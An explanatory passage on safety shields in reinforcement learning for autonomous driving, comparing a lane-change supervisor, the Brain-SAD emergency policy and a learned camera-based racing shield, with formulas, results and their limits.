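Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a shield that predicts what human drivers will do. They tested it on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway in CARLA, where one simulated driver was stuck behind a slower car and might pull out in front of the learner.

The supervisor predicts this decision with a model from behavioural economics, in which the driver weighs being held up against the risk of a collision and anticipates regretting the wrong choice. It then projects the vehicles' positions 0.7 seconds ahead. If the learner's action would bring it too close to another car, the supervisor replaces the action. The car stays in its lane instead of changing lanes, or slows down instead of speeding up.

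The unsupervised learner collided in 129 of 1,500 training episodes (8.6%), while the supervised learner had no collisions. The supervised learner earned much more reward in the first 200 episodes, partly because crashes didn't cut its drives short. Both learning curves levelled off at about the same height around episode 800, but the unsupervised learner's return still fluctuated widely after that because it kept crashing. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues give collision rates for unsupervised learning of 14.5% in training and 3.46% after convergence, without explaining why the training figure differs from 8.6%.

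The test was easy for the supervisor because the simulated drivers followed the same model it used to predict them. The researchers had fitted this model to one person in a driving simulator, and it matched 83% of that person's decisions. It would probably do worse on other people, and some of its wrong predictions could lead to collisions.

### Two policies and a switch

A more recent system combines a constrained policy with emergency limits on actions. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, train one policy for ordinary driving and another for emergencies. Several networks predict the next few moments, and the system computes a "fear" signal from the predicted collision risk and the uncertainty of the predictions. When this signal is high, the emergency policy takes over and has to brake at least as hard as

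$$b_{\text{req}} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2\,(x - x_{\min})}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which the car is closing in on another vehicle, $x$ is the gap and $x_{\min}$ the smallest acceptable gap. Closing in at 8 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres and a minimum of 4, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more.

Rong and colleagues tested the system in the traffic simulator SUMO, at intersections without traffic lights. They measured success, meaning drives without a collision, over three rounds of 150 training drives per scene. In the hardest of three scenes, the rate was 97.1%, or about 13 collisions in 450 drives. They also tested parts of the system separately in the two easier scenes:

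| Version | Success, easiest scene | Success, middle scene |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Ordinary policy only | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Emergency policy only | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Emergency policy without limits on its actions | 86.7% | 82.0% |

The limits on actions prevented many collisions when the emergency policy drove alone. But adding the emergency policy to the ordinary one made almost no difference to safety in the middle scene, about one drive in 450. It had a clearer benefit for speed, cutting the average drive there from 30 seconds to 22. The full system also drove close to other vehicles, with a median time to collision of only 1.0 seconds in the middle scene and 1.1 in the hardest.

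The switch to Brain-SAD's emergency policy is itself learned. If the networks fail to predict a danger, the fear signal stays low and the emergency policy doesn't take over. Brain-SAD therefore has an emergency check but no safety guarantee independent of learning.

### When the premises fail

All of these experiments took place in simulators. A shield can guarantee safety only if it has correct information about the road and a valid model of other road users, and if the car can still take a safe action. These conditions are much easier to meet in a simulator than on a real street.

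A shield with a correct rule can still fail if perception fails. If the cameras miss a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, the shield treats the road as empty and lets the car accelerate. Bouton and colleagues' shield didn't have this problem because it was given everyone's exact position and the other car's intended route.

The shield's model of other road users can be too narrow. In the intersection study, pedestrians walked at about 1 metre per second and never faster than 2. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 8 metres in two seconds, twice as far as the model allows. The shield could then permit an action because its computed probability of being safe is close to 1, even though the child will be in front of the car. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to be conservative for the results to hold in the real world.

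Sometimes no safe action is left. Hard braking was always safe in the intersection study, but on a motorway it can cause a crash if a lorry is following closely. At 72 km/h, where the safe distance is 56.5 metres, another driver may cut in 10 metres ahead. The car can start braking at once, but it may still crash if the other driver brakes hard before the gap has grown. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver who cut in would be to blame. The framework guarantees only that a car following all its rules won't cause an accident, so the car can still be in one.

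The safe distance also depends on how well the car can brake. If worn tyres reduce its braking from 4 to 3 m/s², it needs about 20 metres more to stop than the safe-distance formula allows.

### The cost of caution

A designer can guard against some of these failures by assuming worse behaviour or weaker brakes, but the car then drives more slowly and leaves larger gaps. In dense traffic, other drivers will pull into a gap of 56.5 metres, and the car has to brake each time to restore it. In the intersection study, the shielded learner took about 50% longer than the unshielded one when the only other road user was a car, and nearly 30% longer when both road users were present.

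A safety check that makes overly pessimistic assumptions can leave the car with no permitted action. Bouton and colleagues therefore chose a probability threshold, which lets the car accept a small risk where a strict worst-case rule might keep it waiting forever. The designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as with a collision penalty. But the threshold applies in every state, unlike a limit on the average number of collisions.

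### Driving without the shield

A shield can also keep the policy from learning about danger. In work by Bouton and colleagues, the shielded learner never received the collision penalty because the shield blocked the actions that would have led to a collision. They acknowledge that the learner's value estimates are inaccurate in the states it avoided.

A policy trained with a shield may be unsafe if someone removes the shield or it stops working. If the shield has always blocked accelerating towards a pedestrian, the learner has no experience to correct an overestimate of that action's value, and may choose it once the shield is gone. Bouton and colleagues consider the policy reliable because the safest policy takes over in such states, but that happens only while the shield is working.

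Designers can give the learner some of the missing experience without letting it crash. In the lane-change study, the training program stored each blocked action in the replay buffer with the full collision penalty, so the learner learned which actions the supervisor classified as unsafe. However, a wrongly blocked action gets the same penalty as a real crash, which can make the policy too cautious. Rong and colleagues train the emergency policy to imitate the corrected actions, so that it needs less correction over time.

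Neither method guarantees that the policy is safe on its own. The intersection and lane-change studies report no tests of the shielded learner with its shield switched off. The results for Brain-SAD's emergency policy without limits don't show how a policy trained with limits would drive once they were removed, because that version was presumably trained without them.

### A shield that learns from camera images

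A fixed shield needs a model of the car and exact positions, which a camera-based policy may not have. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) trained a shield that uses only the camera image and the car's speed. Its safety critic estimates how close the car will come to the edge of the track if it drives as safely as it can from now on. If the estimate falls below 3 metres, a second policy, trained only for safety, takes over from the racing policy.

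The critic learns from the target

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma\,\min\{\,\ell(x),\;Q_S(x',u')\,\}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the current distance to the edge, and $Q_S(x',u')$ is the estimate for the next state and the safety policy's action there. For a car 4.1 metres from the edge, with a next estimate of 2.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 2.52. Because of the minimum, a low estimate for a later state lowers the estimates for earlier ones, so the critic can rate a state as unsafe while the car is still well inside the track.

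Training the critic requires the distance to the edge, but this lets it learn from near misses as well as crashes. In a test with a simplified car model whose safe states the researchers knew exactly, this method identified those states more accurately than two methods that learned only from failures. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because distances contain more information than a record of failures.

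Chen and colleagues compared the learned shield with a fixed one on a simulated Thruxton racing circuit in England. The fixed shield used the car's exact position and a simple model of its movement. Early in training, SAC alone completed just over 5% of a lap, while SAC with the fixed shield completed almost 80%. However, the fixed shield braked so often that the car averaged less than 10 km/h at first.

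As SAC learned to drive faster and to avoid triggering the fixed shield, the shield began to intervene too late. Its supposedly safest action was to brake fully and steer towards the centre of the track. This was safe in the shield's simple model, which did not include loss of grip, but at high speed it made the car lose grip and spin. As training went on, the car completed less of the lap.

The learned shield recovered more smoothly and needed a smaller safety margin. It also improved SAC's early performance, even though both the shield and SAC started with random networks. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a shield that estimates safety with a neural network no longer provides a hard guarantee. They suggest training the shield first on a simple car model or recorded driving, and say the next step is to measure the network's errors and restore the guarantee.
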